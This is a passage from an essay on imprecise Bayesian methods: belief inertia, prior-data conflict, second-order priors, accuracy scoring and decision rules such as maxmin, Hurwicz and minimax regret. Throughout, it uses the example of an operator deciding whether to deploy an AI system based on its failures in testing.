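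These arguments are reasonable but don't settle the choice of s, which Bernard lists as an open problem. The choice also affects the operator's decision. At a failure cost of 800, s = 1 gives deployment a value of between +0.20 and +1 per task, so deploying is better under every prior in the set. With s = 2 the range is −0.60 to +1, so the better decision depends on the prior. She would need about 800 clean tests for deploying to be better under every prior with s = 1, and about 1,600 with s = 2. An operator who adopts a set to avoid an arbitrary prior therefore still has to choose s, which her evidence doesn't determine.

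The remaining arbitrariness is easier to see than with a single prior, because she can report the answers for both values of s and a reader can understand the difference as one extra imaginary failure. But using a set has not made the answer less sensitive to the choice of s. On a clean record, the upper end is almost proportional to s, just as the expected rate under a single prior is almost proportional to the number of imaginary failures the prior adds.

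### Belief inertia

A set that includes beta priors of every strength s cannot learn from clean tests, though it may seem more honest than choosing one s. After n clean tests, the upper expected failure rate for strength s is s/(n + s), which approaches 1 as s grows. The upper end for the whole set therefore stays at 1 however many clean tests there are.

Test results do update every prior in the set. Under a prior with strength one million and a mean close to 1, the expected failure rate is still close to 100% after 1,000 clean tests, but it would fall to about 1% after a hundred million. A prior with strength one trillion would still have hardly changed by then. However many clean tests there are, the set contains some prior strong enough to be almost unaffected by them, which philosophers call belief inertia.

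It can also happen with just two possible failure rates. In the earlier example, the clean record multiplied everyone's odds in favour of the lower rate by about 4.5. If the operator's prior weight on the lower rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so could her posterior weight. For example, a prior weight below about 0.2% gives a posterior weight below 1%. A longer clean record makes the multiplier larger, but a small enough prior weight would still give a posterior weight below 1%.

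Joyce accepted cases like this. He thought that if a person knows nothing about a coin's bias, her evidence may leave her opinion about the next toss ranging from 0 to 1 even after she has seen many tosses. Vallinder argues that the problem extends beyond a few strange coins. On Joyce's view, the set should include every prior that is compatible with the evidence. A person starts with hardly any evidence, so her set must include nearly every prior, and then almost all of her later opinions are stuck too.

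I think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants the evidence alone to determine the set.

 The operator's case shows why. If no number of clean tests could lower the upper end, she would have no reason to run any.

### Ways out of inertia

Walley did not see inertia as a problem. He regarded the set of all priors as a trivial model of a trivial state of mind, and saw no reason to expect much from it. The imprecise beta model uses a set that is nearly as wide but can still learn from tests. Its expected failure rate initially ranges from 0 to 1, as it would for someone who knows nothing, but fixing s excludes the priors that test results would barely change.

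This works, but it builds in some opinions that the operator may not have noticed. With s = 2, no prior in the set gives more than a 20% probability to a failure rate between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who knew nothing about the failure rate would have no grounds for ruling out a prior that gave that range 90%.

In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard rejects the widest sets of priors. She argues that a range of 0 to 1 conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence and makes learning impossible in certain cases. An operator with that range for a failure on the next task could not say that she was less confident of a failure than of drawing a black ball from an urn with 999,999 black balls and one white, though most people would say so about most systems. The same comparison counts against the imprecise beta model, because its range for a failure on the next task is 0 to 1 before testing,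 whatever the value of s. An operator who accepts Rinard's argument therefore has to limit the prior means, but the argument does not determine what the limit should be. Such a limit would not prevent inertia by itself. If she allowed means up to 0.9 and left s unlimited, the upper end of her range would stay at 0.9 after any number of clean tests.

Another proposal changes the updating rule to remove priors that gave the observed results a very low probability. Suppose the operator discards every prior that gave her clean record a probability below 5%. After updating, no remaining prior, whatever its shape, can have an expected failure rate above about 0.003. The highest expected rate comes from a prior that puts all its probability on a single failure rate p, and that prior remains only if (1 − p)^1000 is at least 5%. This is the same bound as the rule of three, but it requires no limit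 on s.

The rule discards some priors that learn quickly from the record, along with the stubborn ones. It would discard both the uniform prior, which gave the clean record a probability of 1 in 1,001, and the Jeffreys prior, which gave it about 1 in 56. The result also depends on how she groups the tests. A prior that puts all its probability on a failure rate of 1 in 50 gives 100 clean tests a probability of 13%, so the rule would keep it after ten separate checks on batches of 100. But the same prior gives the whole record a probability of about 2 in a billion, so a single check on all the tests would discard it. She could avoid this by always checking the complete record, but the 5% cut-off would still be her own choice, and a cut-off of 1% would raise the upper end to 0.0046. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which outlines the proposal, says that it needs more work.

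The remaining option is to admit that learning from experience requires assumptions that experience does not supply. Vallinder thinks that those who favour sets have to accept this and treat the choice of the initial set as largely subjective. They then lose much of their advantage over people who hold a single subjective prior, whom they criticise for going beyond the evidence. The advantage does shrink, but an operator who assumes only that s is at most 2 still assumes less than one who also picks a value for t.

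Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem inertia is. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it does not affect a large class of sets. Moss (2021), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes that rules of rationality can apply to a set as a whole instead of to each member. Xu (2025), however, argues in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia can make a person's opinion depend on the order in which she gets evidence and becomes aware of new possibilities. Two operators with the same evidence and the same list of possibilities might then end up with different opinions because one thought of a new kind of failure before testing and the other thought of it afterwards.

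### Imperfect test records

Limiting s is not always enough. The imprecise beta model assumes that the tests are graded without error. Under that assumption, a system that fails on every task cannot pass a single test, so one clean result refutes the most pessimistic hypothesis. But if reviewers miss 1% of failures, a system that always fails would get a clean record in 1,000 tests with probability 10^−2000. Because this probability isn't zero, the set contains priors that put so much weight on constant failure that even a clean record barely changes them, and the upper expected failure rate stays at 1.

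The operator can repair this by limiting the prior means as well. If she keeps s = 2 and excludes every prior with a mean failure rate above one half, the upper end after the clean record is about 0.001. This assumption is mild, since few people would test a system they expected to fail on more than half its tasks, but nobody would think to make it from looking at the test results.

Missing information can also keep an interval wide. Troffaes and Coolen consider a system with two components that fails only if both components fail. An AI system with an automatic checker has this structure, since a bad output gets through only if the checker misses it. Suppose engineers record only the AI system's result in 500 trials and only the checker's result in another 500. Each component fails 20 times. If the engineers assume the two fail independently, then with s = 2 the probability of a joint failure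 is between 0.0016 and 0.0019. If they drop that assumption and also allow for selective reporting, the formula gives a range of 0 to 0.042.

A hundred times as many trials of the same kind, with the same frequencies, would reduce the upper end only to 0.040. The engineers would know precisely how often each component fails, but not how often they fail together. To find out, they would have to record both components' results in the same trial.

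### When the tests contradict the priors

An operator with some knowledge of similar systems can use a narrower range of prior means. Suppose earlier versions failed on between 1 and 2 tasks in 1,000, and she gives this history the weight of 1,000 tests. Her set contains the beta priors with s = 1,000 and t between 0.001 and 0.002. After k failures in n tests, the width of her interval is

s × (0.002 − 0.001)/(n + s)

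This formula does not include the number of failures, so with 1,000 tests the width is 0.0005 whether the new version fails once, as she expected, or 20 times. With 20 failures, her expected failure rate runs from 0.0105 to 0.0110. This range is narrow, yet neither source of information supports it, since the old versions suggested a rate of at most 0.002 and the tests suggest 0.02. Statisticians call such a clash prior-data conflict, and a method designed to represent uncertainty should arguably give a wider range when it happens.

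Letting s vary fixes this. Walley's 1991 book had already described sets in which both s and t vary over a range. Suppose the operator thinks the old record should count for between 100 and 1,000 tests.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Expected failure rate, s = 1,000 | Expected failure rate, s from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 to 0.0010 | 0.0001 to 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0010 to 0.0015 | 0.0010 to 0.0015 |
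| 20 | 0.0105 to 0.0110 | 0.0105 to 0.0184 |

Each posterior mean is a weighted average of a prior mean and the observed frequency. The further apart these two are, the more the posterior mean depends on the weights. Varying s therefore adds nothing to the width of the interval of posterior means when the two are close, but widens it when they are far apart. After 20 failures, the interval is about sixteen times as wide as with a fixed s.

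The repair has limits. Even the wider interval does not reach the observed frequency of 0.02, because every prior in the set still gives the old versions some weight. If the new version is a different kind of system, the operator should let s go down to zero. She must also keep an upper limit on s, because belief inertia returns without one. On a clean record, varying s only lowers the bottom of the interval. The top still comes from the prior with the largest s, so a cautious operator gains nothing.

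### Failure rates of components

Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) applied the same approach to physical equipment in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*. They studied systems with redundant components, where a single cause can disable more than one component at once. The failure rate in these systems is the number of failures per hour of operation, not a share of tasks, so they used gamma priors, which cover all positive rates.

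A gamma prior in their notation has an expected failure rate v and a strength u, measured in hours. After M failures in T hours, the expected rate is

(M + uv)/(T + u)

which has the same form as the beta formula. For example, suppose an engineer expects between 1 and 3 failures per 10,000 hours and gives this expectation the weight of 5,000 hours. If she then sees 4 failures in 20,000 hours, her expected rate runs from 1.8 to 2.2 per 10,000 hours. Troffaes and colleagues found that the choice of u was not crucial for this kind of estimate, because records for individual components seldom show zero failures.

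Joint failures were harder to estimate. In one example, engineers had recorded 36 failure events in a system with four redundant components. A single component failed in 35 of them, and two failed together in the other. Nobody had seen all four fail at once, which is the event redundancy is supposed to prevent. Before seeing the data, the analyst expected all four to fail in 0.5% of failure events. Troffaes and colleagues considered strengths from 1 to 10 reasonable here. With a strength of 1, the expected share of failure events that disable all four components is about 1 in 7,400, and with a strength of 10 it is about 1 in 920. The data are the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from the weight the analyst gives her prior expectation.

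## Weight of evidence and second-order priors

A set of priors takes more work than a single prior, and someone still has to choose its limits. Philosophers who favor a set argue mainly that thin evidence does not justify any single distribution. Their critics answer that a single distribution over failure rates already reflects how thin the evidence is.

### The argument from evidence

Joyce put forward the best-known version of the argument in 2005 and developed it in 2010. In outline, it runs:

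1. A person's degrees of belief should reflect her evidence and nothing more.
2. Some evidence does not favour any one degree of belief over its neighbours.
3. Anyone who holds a single degree of belief on such evidence is taking a more definite view than the evidence supports.
4. She should therefore have a range of degrees of belief instead.

In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga quotes Joyce's claim that imprecise opinions are "the proper response to unspecific evidence" and Levi's view that a numerical judgement could be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

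Joyce's example is a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Under a uniform prior over the bias, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely in 100 tosses, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This is slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether anyone knows enough about the coin to call it a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead. An operator who puts a uniform prior on an untested AI system's failure rate assigns the same probability to fewer than 17 failures in 100 tasks, and that precision seems just as hard to defend.

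Each step of the argument is open to dispute. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes how requiring beliefs to reflect only evidence conflicts with single priors, which people hold before the evidence arrives. But the same requirement leads to belief inertia when people use sets of priors. The requirement can also seem too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions William James's view that people may believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence. That may be acceptable for private opinions, but it is a poor defence for someone whose system has harmed other people.

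It is also unclear when evidence fails to favour a single number. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) finds two accounts among those who favour sets. On one, evidence is imprecise unless it establishes the chance of the event. People almost never know a chance for certain, so even an operator with a million recorded tasks would have to keep an extremely wide range. On the other, evidence is imprecise when it conflicts or is very scarce. Elga gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Few people would feel that this evidence supported a particular probability of toothpaste coming next. The second account is more plausible, but it has no clear boundary, and 1,000 clean tests are much better evidence than three objects from a bag.

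Carr mainly attacks the claim that a single degree of belief is too definite. An operator whose probability of a failure on the next task is 0.001 need not believe that the system fails once in 1,000 tasks. She can consistently say that she has little idea what the failure rate is and doubts that it is very close to 0.001. The number precisely describes her state of mind, but it does not imply that she has precise knowledge of the system.

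Carr adds that unclear requirements do not create a requirement to be unclear. Suppose someone promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and he wears a pair that is borderline neon yellow. It may be unclear whether the promiser owes him the money, but she has no duty to pay him in some unclear way. Similarly, it may be unclear which degree of belief the evidence supports, but this does not require the operator to have an unclear degree of belief.

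This is a good answer to the complaint about a single number for the next task, but it is less convincing about the prior as a whole. An operator with the uniform prior is nearly certain that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, and that is an opinion about the system, not just a fact about her. Carr would allow her to doubt whether her evidence supports that opinion, but she would still have to act on the opinion.

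### Two systems with the same expected failure rate

Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight seems at first to count against single priors. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem with a coin of unknown bias. A person with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she then sees a very long run of tosses, half of them heads, her probability for heads is still 1/2, although she has learned a great deal about the coin. Philosophers call this the paradox of ideal evidence.

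The defender of single priors replies that the person's opinion about the next toss has not changed, but her distribution over the coin's bias has become much narrower. The same is true of failure rates. System A has passed all 1,000 of its tests, and system B has failed 1,000 times in 1,002,000 tasks. The table uses a uniform prior for both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
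| Central 95% range of failure rates | 0.00003 to 0.0037 | 0.00094 to 0.0011 |
| Chance of 1,000 more clean tasks | 50% | 37% |
| Chance of at least five failures in 1,000 more tasks | 3% | 0.4% |

The two systems have almost the same probability of failing on the next task. They differ over longer runs because system A's failure rate might be very low or rather high, while system B's is almost certainly about 1 in 1,000. System A is therefore more likely to complete the next 1,000 tasks without a failure, and also more likely to fail at least five times. An operator with a single prior can distinguish the systems if she keeps the whole distribution rather than reducing it to an average.

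The two systems can also be worth different amounts to her. If a failure costs 800, each has an expected value of about +0.20 per task. Over a million tasks, she will almost certainly make a profit with system B, but she has about a 15% chance of losing more than 500,000 units with system A. If a loss of that size would bankrupt her, she would prefer system B under an ordinary utility function, even with a single prior.

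### Resilience

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used "resilience" to mean the stability of a probability when new evidence arrives. Carr applies the idea to coins. If a coin lands heads three times in a row, someone who was certain it was fair keeps a probability of 1/2 for heads on the next toss. Someone who began with a uniform prior over the coin's bias moves from 1/2 to 4/5.

The operator's estimate for system A has little resilience. One failure on the next test would double her expected failure rate to 0.0020 and lower the value of deployment from +0.20 to −0.60. Another 1,000 clean tests would instead halve the expected rate to 0.0005. For system B, either result would change the expected failure rate by only about 0.1%.

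Resilience affects how much further tests are worth. Suppose she plans to run 100,000 tasks and can run 1,000 extra tests first. For system B, the tests would be worth nothing, since she would change her mind only if she saw more than 250 failures. For system A, she has a 50% chance of seeing no failures, which would raise the value of deployment to +0.60 per task. She has a 25% chance of seeing one, which would leave the value at +0.20. If she saw two or more, she would not deploy and would earn nothing. On average she would earn 0.35 units per task instead of 0.20, so the extra tests are worth about 15,000 units. A single prior can therefore justify caution in the form of more testing.

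### What disappears in the average

This reply doesn't apply if the operator has only one task and cannot test further. Only the average failure rate then affects her expected utility, so she has no reason to prefer system B. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same effect with two boxes of marbles. The marbles in the first box have known payoffs that average zero, while some payoffs in the second are unknown. An agent who thinks each unknown payoff is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1 also expects an average of zero from the second box, so she has no preference between the boxes unless she dislikes variable payoffs.

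A distribution over the candidate chances is a second-order prior. Anyone who averages over it gets a single probability for the next event and treats it as she would a known chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that resilience can describe the difference between a fair coin and an unfamiliar one, but does not give a person a reason to prefer betting on the fair coin. She could adopt a rule that favours resilient probabilities, but only by giving up ordinary expected utility. One such rule, the smooth ambiguity rule, uses a second-order prior without averaging it into a single probability.

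Whether this is a fault depends on whether people ought to prefer the fair coin. Someone who thinks the preference is irrational will consider it an advantage that second-order priors don't support it.

The other complaint is that the second-order prior may itself lack support. Systems A and B have the same expected failure rate only because the table uses a uniform prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, system A's expected rate falls to 0.0005, while system B's stays at about 0.0010. The operator would then think A is the better system, even though she has learned nothing new about either. So the spread of a distribution does not fully show how little evidence there is, because the spread also depends on the prior.

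A set of priors makes this dependence visible. Under the imprecise beta model with s = 2, system B's expected failure rate runs from 0.000998 to 0.001000, a range 1,000 times narrower than system A's. At a failure cost of 800, deploying B is worth +0.20 under every prior in the set, but whether it is better to deploy A depends on the prior.

The width of the range might therefore seem to be a good measure of weight, and it has a natural interpretation. In the earlier example with a record of older versions, the operator's lower probability was 46% for 1,000 clean tasks and 33% for at least one failure. If a lower probability measures how far the evidence supports a claim, then the remaining 21%, which is the width of the range, measures how far the evidence supports neither claim. For a single prior, the two probabilities always add up to 100%, so the remainder is always zero.

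But a range of probabilities can widen even as the weight of evidence grows. Suppose one reliable witness tells a gambler that a coin favours heads, and an equally reliable witness then tells him it favours tails. He now has more evidence, yet his range might reasonably be wider. The operator's range also widened in the earlier case where 20 failures contradicted the old record. Peden (2018) nevertheless defends imprecision as a measure of weight against a range of objections. Imprecision works best as a measure when the evidence is all of one kind, as with repeated tests from the same mix of tasks. When sources conflict, an operator who reports only a wide range leaves out the useful information that she has plenty of evidence and that it conflicts.

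### Priors over priors

If the operator doesn't know which prior to use, she could put probabilities on the priors themselves. The philosopher Daniel Lassiter proposed this in 2020 as an alternative to sets of priors. He drew on hierarchical models, which statisticians and cognitive scientists use to learn about several levels at once. In the operator's case, the bottom level is the result of each task, the next is the failure rate, and the one above that is how much the record of earlier versions should count.

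Suppose those versions failed once in 1,000 tasks on average, and the operator gives equal probability to two views: that this history deserves the weight of 100 tests, or that it deserves the weight of 10,000. The lighter prior gave a clean record in 1,000 tests a probability of 79%, and the heavier one gave it 39%. After a clean record, her probability for the lighter weighting therefore rises from 50% to 67%. Her expected failure rate is

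0.67 × 0.00009 + 0.33 × 0.00091 = 0.00036

and at a failure cost of 1,500, deployment is worth +0.46 per task.

If she kept the two priors as a set instead, she would not favour the lighter one for predicting better, and the value of deployment would range from −0.36 to +0.86. Lassiter sees more plausible learning as an advantage of hierarchical models over sets, including when the learning starts from near-total ignorance.

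The equal weights are hard to justify. If the operator had begun with a 10% probability for the lighter weighting, that probability would have risen to only 18%, and deployment would have been worth about −0.14. She deploys if she started above roughly 17%. Her problem is close to the one she began with, when she had to choose a weight for one of two failure rates. Hierarchical models are much more convincing when the evidence includes many similar systems. With failure counts for 50 earlier updates, she could see how much the failure rate usually changes between versions, but with only one predecessor, the upper level of the model is mostly a guess.

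Carr's second-order probabilities are instead probabilities that a given opinion is the one the evidence supports, so they express uncertainty about what it is rational to believe. She reaches this proposal by asking those who favour sets to explain the limits of their ranges. Suppose someone's range for the probability that the next object from the bag is toothpaste is 0.2 to 0.8. The evidence hardly seems able to support an upper limit of 0.8 over one of 0.80001. If both ranges are acceptable, a defender of single priors can equally say that several single numbers are acceptable. A range of 0 to 1 would avoid the problem, but people would then have informative opinions about almost nothing.

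Carr thinks the best remaining answer is that the set's limits are vague. On this view, some priors fit the evidence well, some badly and some only partly, so each should have a weight. Carr argues that these weights are just a reasonable person's degrees of belief about which priors fit her evidence, which makes the set an unnecessary addition to an ordinary single prior. She also thinks that a set without weights discards information, since it records which chances a person has not ruled out but not how likely that person thinks each one is.

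The argument is less decisive if the weights have another use. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed a set in which each prior has a weight that rises or falls according to how well the prior predicted the evidence. If the uniform and log-uniform priors started with equal weights, the uniform prior would have about 1/460 of the log-uniform prior's weight after 1,000 clean tests. The person then uses the weights in a cautious decision rule, without ever averaging the priors into one. Someone who chooses this way will sometimes act differently from anyone with a single prior, so her set does make a difference. Carr's argument from evidence does not settle whether she ought to choose this way, because that is a question about decisions.

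Carr's own proposal gives the operator little practical help. Carr declines to say which degree of belief is rational on imprecise evidence, because she thinks people should be uncertain about that. On the most conservative version of her view, doubts about whether a degree of belief is rational do not affect how to act on it, so two operators with the same prior would make the same decision even if one felt sure of it and the other strongly doubted it.

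### Best guesses

People who work on the long-run effects of charity and policy returned to these problems in online discussions in 2025. Defenders of sets admitted that the exact limits of a range are arbitrary, because putting a vague opinion into numbers always involves some arbitrary rounding. But they argued that choosing a single number involves a further arbitrary choice, because the person must also decide how to balance considerations that she has no idea how to balance. On this view, an operator who reports a range of 1,000 to 5,000 tests for the old record has only rounded arbitrarily, while one who reports 2,700 has also balanced the considerations arbitrarily.

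Critics replied that the operator needs some standard for deciding when an intuition is too weak to count, and that this standard looks arbitrary too. The defenders accepted that their principles were fuzzy but denied that this was a positive reason to prefer a single number. They seem right that arbitrary limits are not enough to reject the range, but this doesn't show that the range is better than the number.

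They also disagreed about forced choices. If someone made the operator name a single weight for the old record, she might say 2,700. The defenders argued that this would not show she believed it, any more than picking one of two identical cans shows that a shopper thinks it is better. Critics answered that many decisions are forced in the same way, since the operator has to either deploy or hold back. If her best guess is even slightly better than chance, they said, ignoring it wastes information.

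The best forecasters give precise probabilities for political events and do considerably better than chance, which is some evidence on that point. But they have had a lot of practice on questions whose answers soon became known. An operator has a similar reason to trust her next guess about a failure rate if her past guesses have proved accurate. If nobody has checked them, the forecasters' success gives her little reason to trust the next one.

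### Accuracy

Another way to compare single numbers with ranges is by how close they come to the truth. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a degree of belief once the outcome is known. The most familiar one, the Brier score, is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the operator gives a probability of 0.37 to the next 1,000 tasks being clean, her penalty is 0.63², or 0.40, if they are clean and 0.37², or 0.14, if they are not. Given her own probability, she expects a penalty of 0.233. She would expect a higher penalty from reporting any other number; reporting 0.5, for example, would give a penalty of 0.25 either way. A rule is strictly proper if, whatever her degree of belief, she expects a lower penalty from reporting it than from reporting anything else.

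In 2012 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. The difficulty arises even with a single event. Suppose a rule gives the range 46% to 67% the same penalty whether or not the 1,000 tasks are clean.

- If the penalty is more than 0.25, a probability of 0.5 does better whatever happens.
- If it is exactly 0.25, the range and the probability of 0.5 always tie.
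- If it is less than 0.25, the range does better whatever happens, so nobody who cares about accuracy should ever hold a probability of 0.5, even for a fair coin.

Rewarding a range for containing the truth does not help, because the range from 0 to 1 always contains it and so would always get the top score. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that, on plausible assumptions about how to measure accuracy, someone who cares only about accuracy cannot be required to have imprecise opinions. She thought it was hard to explain why such a person would even be permitted to have them.

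This is awkward for Joyce, who had argued in 1998 that closeness to the truth is what makes degrees of belief rational. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that he cannot keep both that view and his support for sets. Joyce responded by giving up the assumption that a single number can measure accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to weaken the demand for strict propriety, so that a rational person need not expect her own opinion to be more accurate than every alternative, as long as she does not expect any alternative to be more accurate. This leaves room for sets, but gives the operator no reason to choose a set over a single prior that she expects to do equally well.

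Jason Konek, another philosopher, tries to provide that reason. He proposes that people choose their opinions using a cautious decision rule, which gives extra weight to the worst expected accuracy over a set of possible chances. With suitable measures of accuracy, the rule leads to imprecise opinions, and Konek concludes that someone who adopts a precise opinion on thin evidence takes too great a risk with her accuracy. His argument will mostly appeal to people who already accept this kind of caution. A defender of single priors would choose her opinions by their average accuracy, for the same reason she would decide whether to deploy the system by average utility.

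Radzvilas and colleagues used simulations, rather than arguments from principle, to compare sets of priors with a single prior. Simulated players watched tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and could bet on every fifth toss or abstain. In the team's earlier work with this kind of game, players with wide sets of priors learned more slowly and earned less than a player with a single uniform prior, and no decision rule the researchers tried removed the disadvantage. In the 2024 study they replaced the usual updating method with one from Dempster–Shafer theory, a related way of representing uncertainty, and the disadvantage remained.

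These results are evidence against using very wide sets of priors when people have to learn quickly, but the game put cautious players at an unusual disadvantage. A bet on tails was the other side of a bet on heads, so whatever the coin's bias, at least one of the two bets had an expected return of zero or more. A player who knew the bias would never have gained by abstaining. An operator cannot bet against her own deployment, so if the failure rate is above break-even, her best option is not to deploy.

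## Decision rules for sets of priors

Holding back an AI system is worth 0 under every prior, so an operator with a single prior deploys her system if its expected utility is above zero. With a set of priors she has a range of expected utilities, and if that range includes zero she needs a further rule to choose. For example, after 1,000 clean tests and with a failure cost of 800, deployment is worth about +0.20 per task under the uniform prior, but anything from −0.60 to +1 under the imprecise beta model with s = 2. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, which give different answers in this example.

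### Choosing by the worst case

Maxmin expected utility, which statisticians call Gamma-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the set of priors is highest. The lowest expected utility is −0.60 for deployment and 0 for holding back, so the operator holds back. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the worst prior in the set for the player.

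This caution delays deployment. On a clean record, the uniform prior allows deployment after 799 tests, while maxmin with s = 2 requires 1,599. A system that fails once in 2,000 tasks, which is worth deploying, has a 67% chance of passing all 799 tests and a 45% chance of passing all 1,599. For a system that fails once in 500 tasks, which loses money, the chances are 20% and 4%. The maxmin operator is therefore much less likely to deploy a bad system on a clean record, but more often delays a good one. After a single failure, she needs 2,399 tests in total.

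Critics of maxmin object that the most extreme prior in the set determines the decision. With s = 2, deployment loses money only under priors with a mean failure rate above about 63%. Such priors fit the test record very badly. Under one with a mean of 99%, for example, the probability of 1,000 clean tests was about 1 in 43 million. If the operator dropped every prior with a mean above one half, the worst value of deployment would rise to +0.20, and she would deploy under maxmin.

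A defender of maxmin can blame a bad result on the set of priors instead of the rule, since nobody has to include priors that she does not take seriously. This is reasonable, but it makes the decision depend heavily on which extreme priors the set includes. Adding one such prior may reverse a maxmin operator's decision, whereas an expected-utility maximiser who gives the same prior a little weight changes her answer only slightly.

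### The axioms behind maxmin

Economists take maxmin seriously partly because of a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989). Like Savage, they started from axioms about preferences between acts. Their acts can have lotteries as outcomes, so one can mix two acts, for instance by tossing a fair coin to choose between them.

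Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom, which in this setting plays the part of Savage's sure-thing principle. Independence requires that if a person prefers one act to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third act. Their weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires this only when the third act is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state of the world. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

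Suppose the operator's probability that the next 1,000 tasks are all clean runs from 40% to 60%. One ticket pays 1 unit if they are all clean, and another pays 1 unit if at least one fails. Each has a worst-case value of 0.40, so she is indifferent between them. But if a fair coin decides which ticket she gets, her chance of winning is 50% under every prior in the set, so she values the coin toss at 0.50. Full independence would require her to be indifferent between the coin toss and either ticket. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought this axiom leaves no room for hedging, in which one act pays off where the other does badly. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so they kept independence for that case.

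They proved that a person whose preferences meet the usual conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, satisfies these axioms exactly when she ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine exactly one such set that is closed and contains all weighted averages of its members.

The result gives maxmin a foundation comparable to Savage's for expected utility, but it has a similar limit, because the theorem does not identify which priors the evidence supports. It derives a set from a person's choices, and someone may behave as if her set were wide either because she knows little or because she is very cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, tried to separate these two causes. In a draft of that paper, they argued that treating the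 set as pure belief avoids the confusion, but that maxmin then gives everyone the same extreme attitude of caring only about the worst case.

### Between the worst case and the best

A less extreme rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. Economists also call it alpha-maxmin, where alpha is the weight on the worst case. For the operator, deployment is worth

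alpha × (−0.60) + (1 − alpha) × 1

which is positive if alpha is below about 0.63. With alpha = 0.5 she deploys at a value of +0.20, and with alpha = 0.75 she holds back at −0.20.

The +0.20 matches the value under the uniform prior because, with s = 2, the midpoint of the range of expected failure rates after k failures in n tests is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the expected failure rate under the uniform prior. So an operator who weights the two ends of the range equally makes the same deployment decision as one who uses the rule of succession, whatever the test results. An operator with any other alpha decides about deployment as if she had a single beta prior with a mean of alpha.

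The rule still differs from a single prior when she considers other bets. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that pays her 800 for every failure. The worst case for deployment is a high failure rate, but the worst case for the contract is a low one. With alpha = 0.75, she puts the expected cost of failures at 1.20 per task when she considers deployment but values the contract at only 0.40 per task, and no single prior gives both figures. Because she is cautious about each bet separately, she undervalues the contract as protection unless she evaluates the two together.

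The test record does not determine alpha, and it is hard to say what should. The operator has to choose it according to how cautious she wants to be, but she can state that choice separately from her set of priors.

### Regret

Maxmin counts the losses from deploying a bad system but ignores the gains the operator misses by holding back a good one. Minimax regret counts both. For each prior, the operator's regret for an option is how much more she could have expected from the best option under that prior. She picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Deploying has a largest regret of 0.60, under the most pessimistic prior, and holding back has a largest regret of 1, under the most optimistic, so she deploys.

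When the only options are deploying and holding back, minimax regret amounts to checking whether the midpoint of the range is above zero. With s = 2, it therefore agrees with the uniform prior here, as does the equal-weight Hurwicz rule.

A different measure of regret can reverse the answer. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) compare each option with the best choice once the outcome is known. If the operator is deciding about one task, the outcome is whether the system fails on it. Deploying on a task that fails leaves her 799 units worse off than holding back, so her expected regret under the most pessimistic prior is 799 × 0.002, or about 1.6. Holding back on a task that would have succeeded leaves her 1 unit worse off, so her expected regret from holding back is at most 1 under any prior. She should therefore hold back by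 this measure.

If an operator who uses minimax regret decides about a million tasks at once, she will later know roughly what the failure rate was, so she would not regret deploying a good system just because it sometimes failed. The largest expected regret for deploying falls to about 0.74 per task, compared with 1 for holding back, so she deploys. An operator who uses this rule must therefore specify whether she is judging a single task or the whole deployment in hindsight.

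Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the operator has only 500 clean tests, so that deployment is worth between −2.19 and +1. When she compares expected values under each prior, her largest regret is 2.19 for deploying and 1 for not deploying, so she does not deploy. A client then offers her a contract for three times as many tasks. Under the most optimistic prior this contract would earn 3, so her largest regret for not deploying rises to 3, while her largest regret for the original deployment stays at 2.19. She rejects the larger contract, which has a possible regret of 6.56, but its availability makes her choose the original deployment. Under expected utility or maxmin, adding an option that she rejects would not change her choice between the other two. Halpern and Leung describe a similar reversal for a delivery robot that has dropped a box of cupcakes.

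Some people accept this dependence, since what a person gives up by choosing one option depends on which others were available. It is awkward for an organisation, though, because someone who wants a system deployed could change the decision by adding a proposal that nobody would accept.

### Weighting priors by how well they predicted

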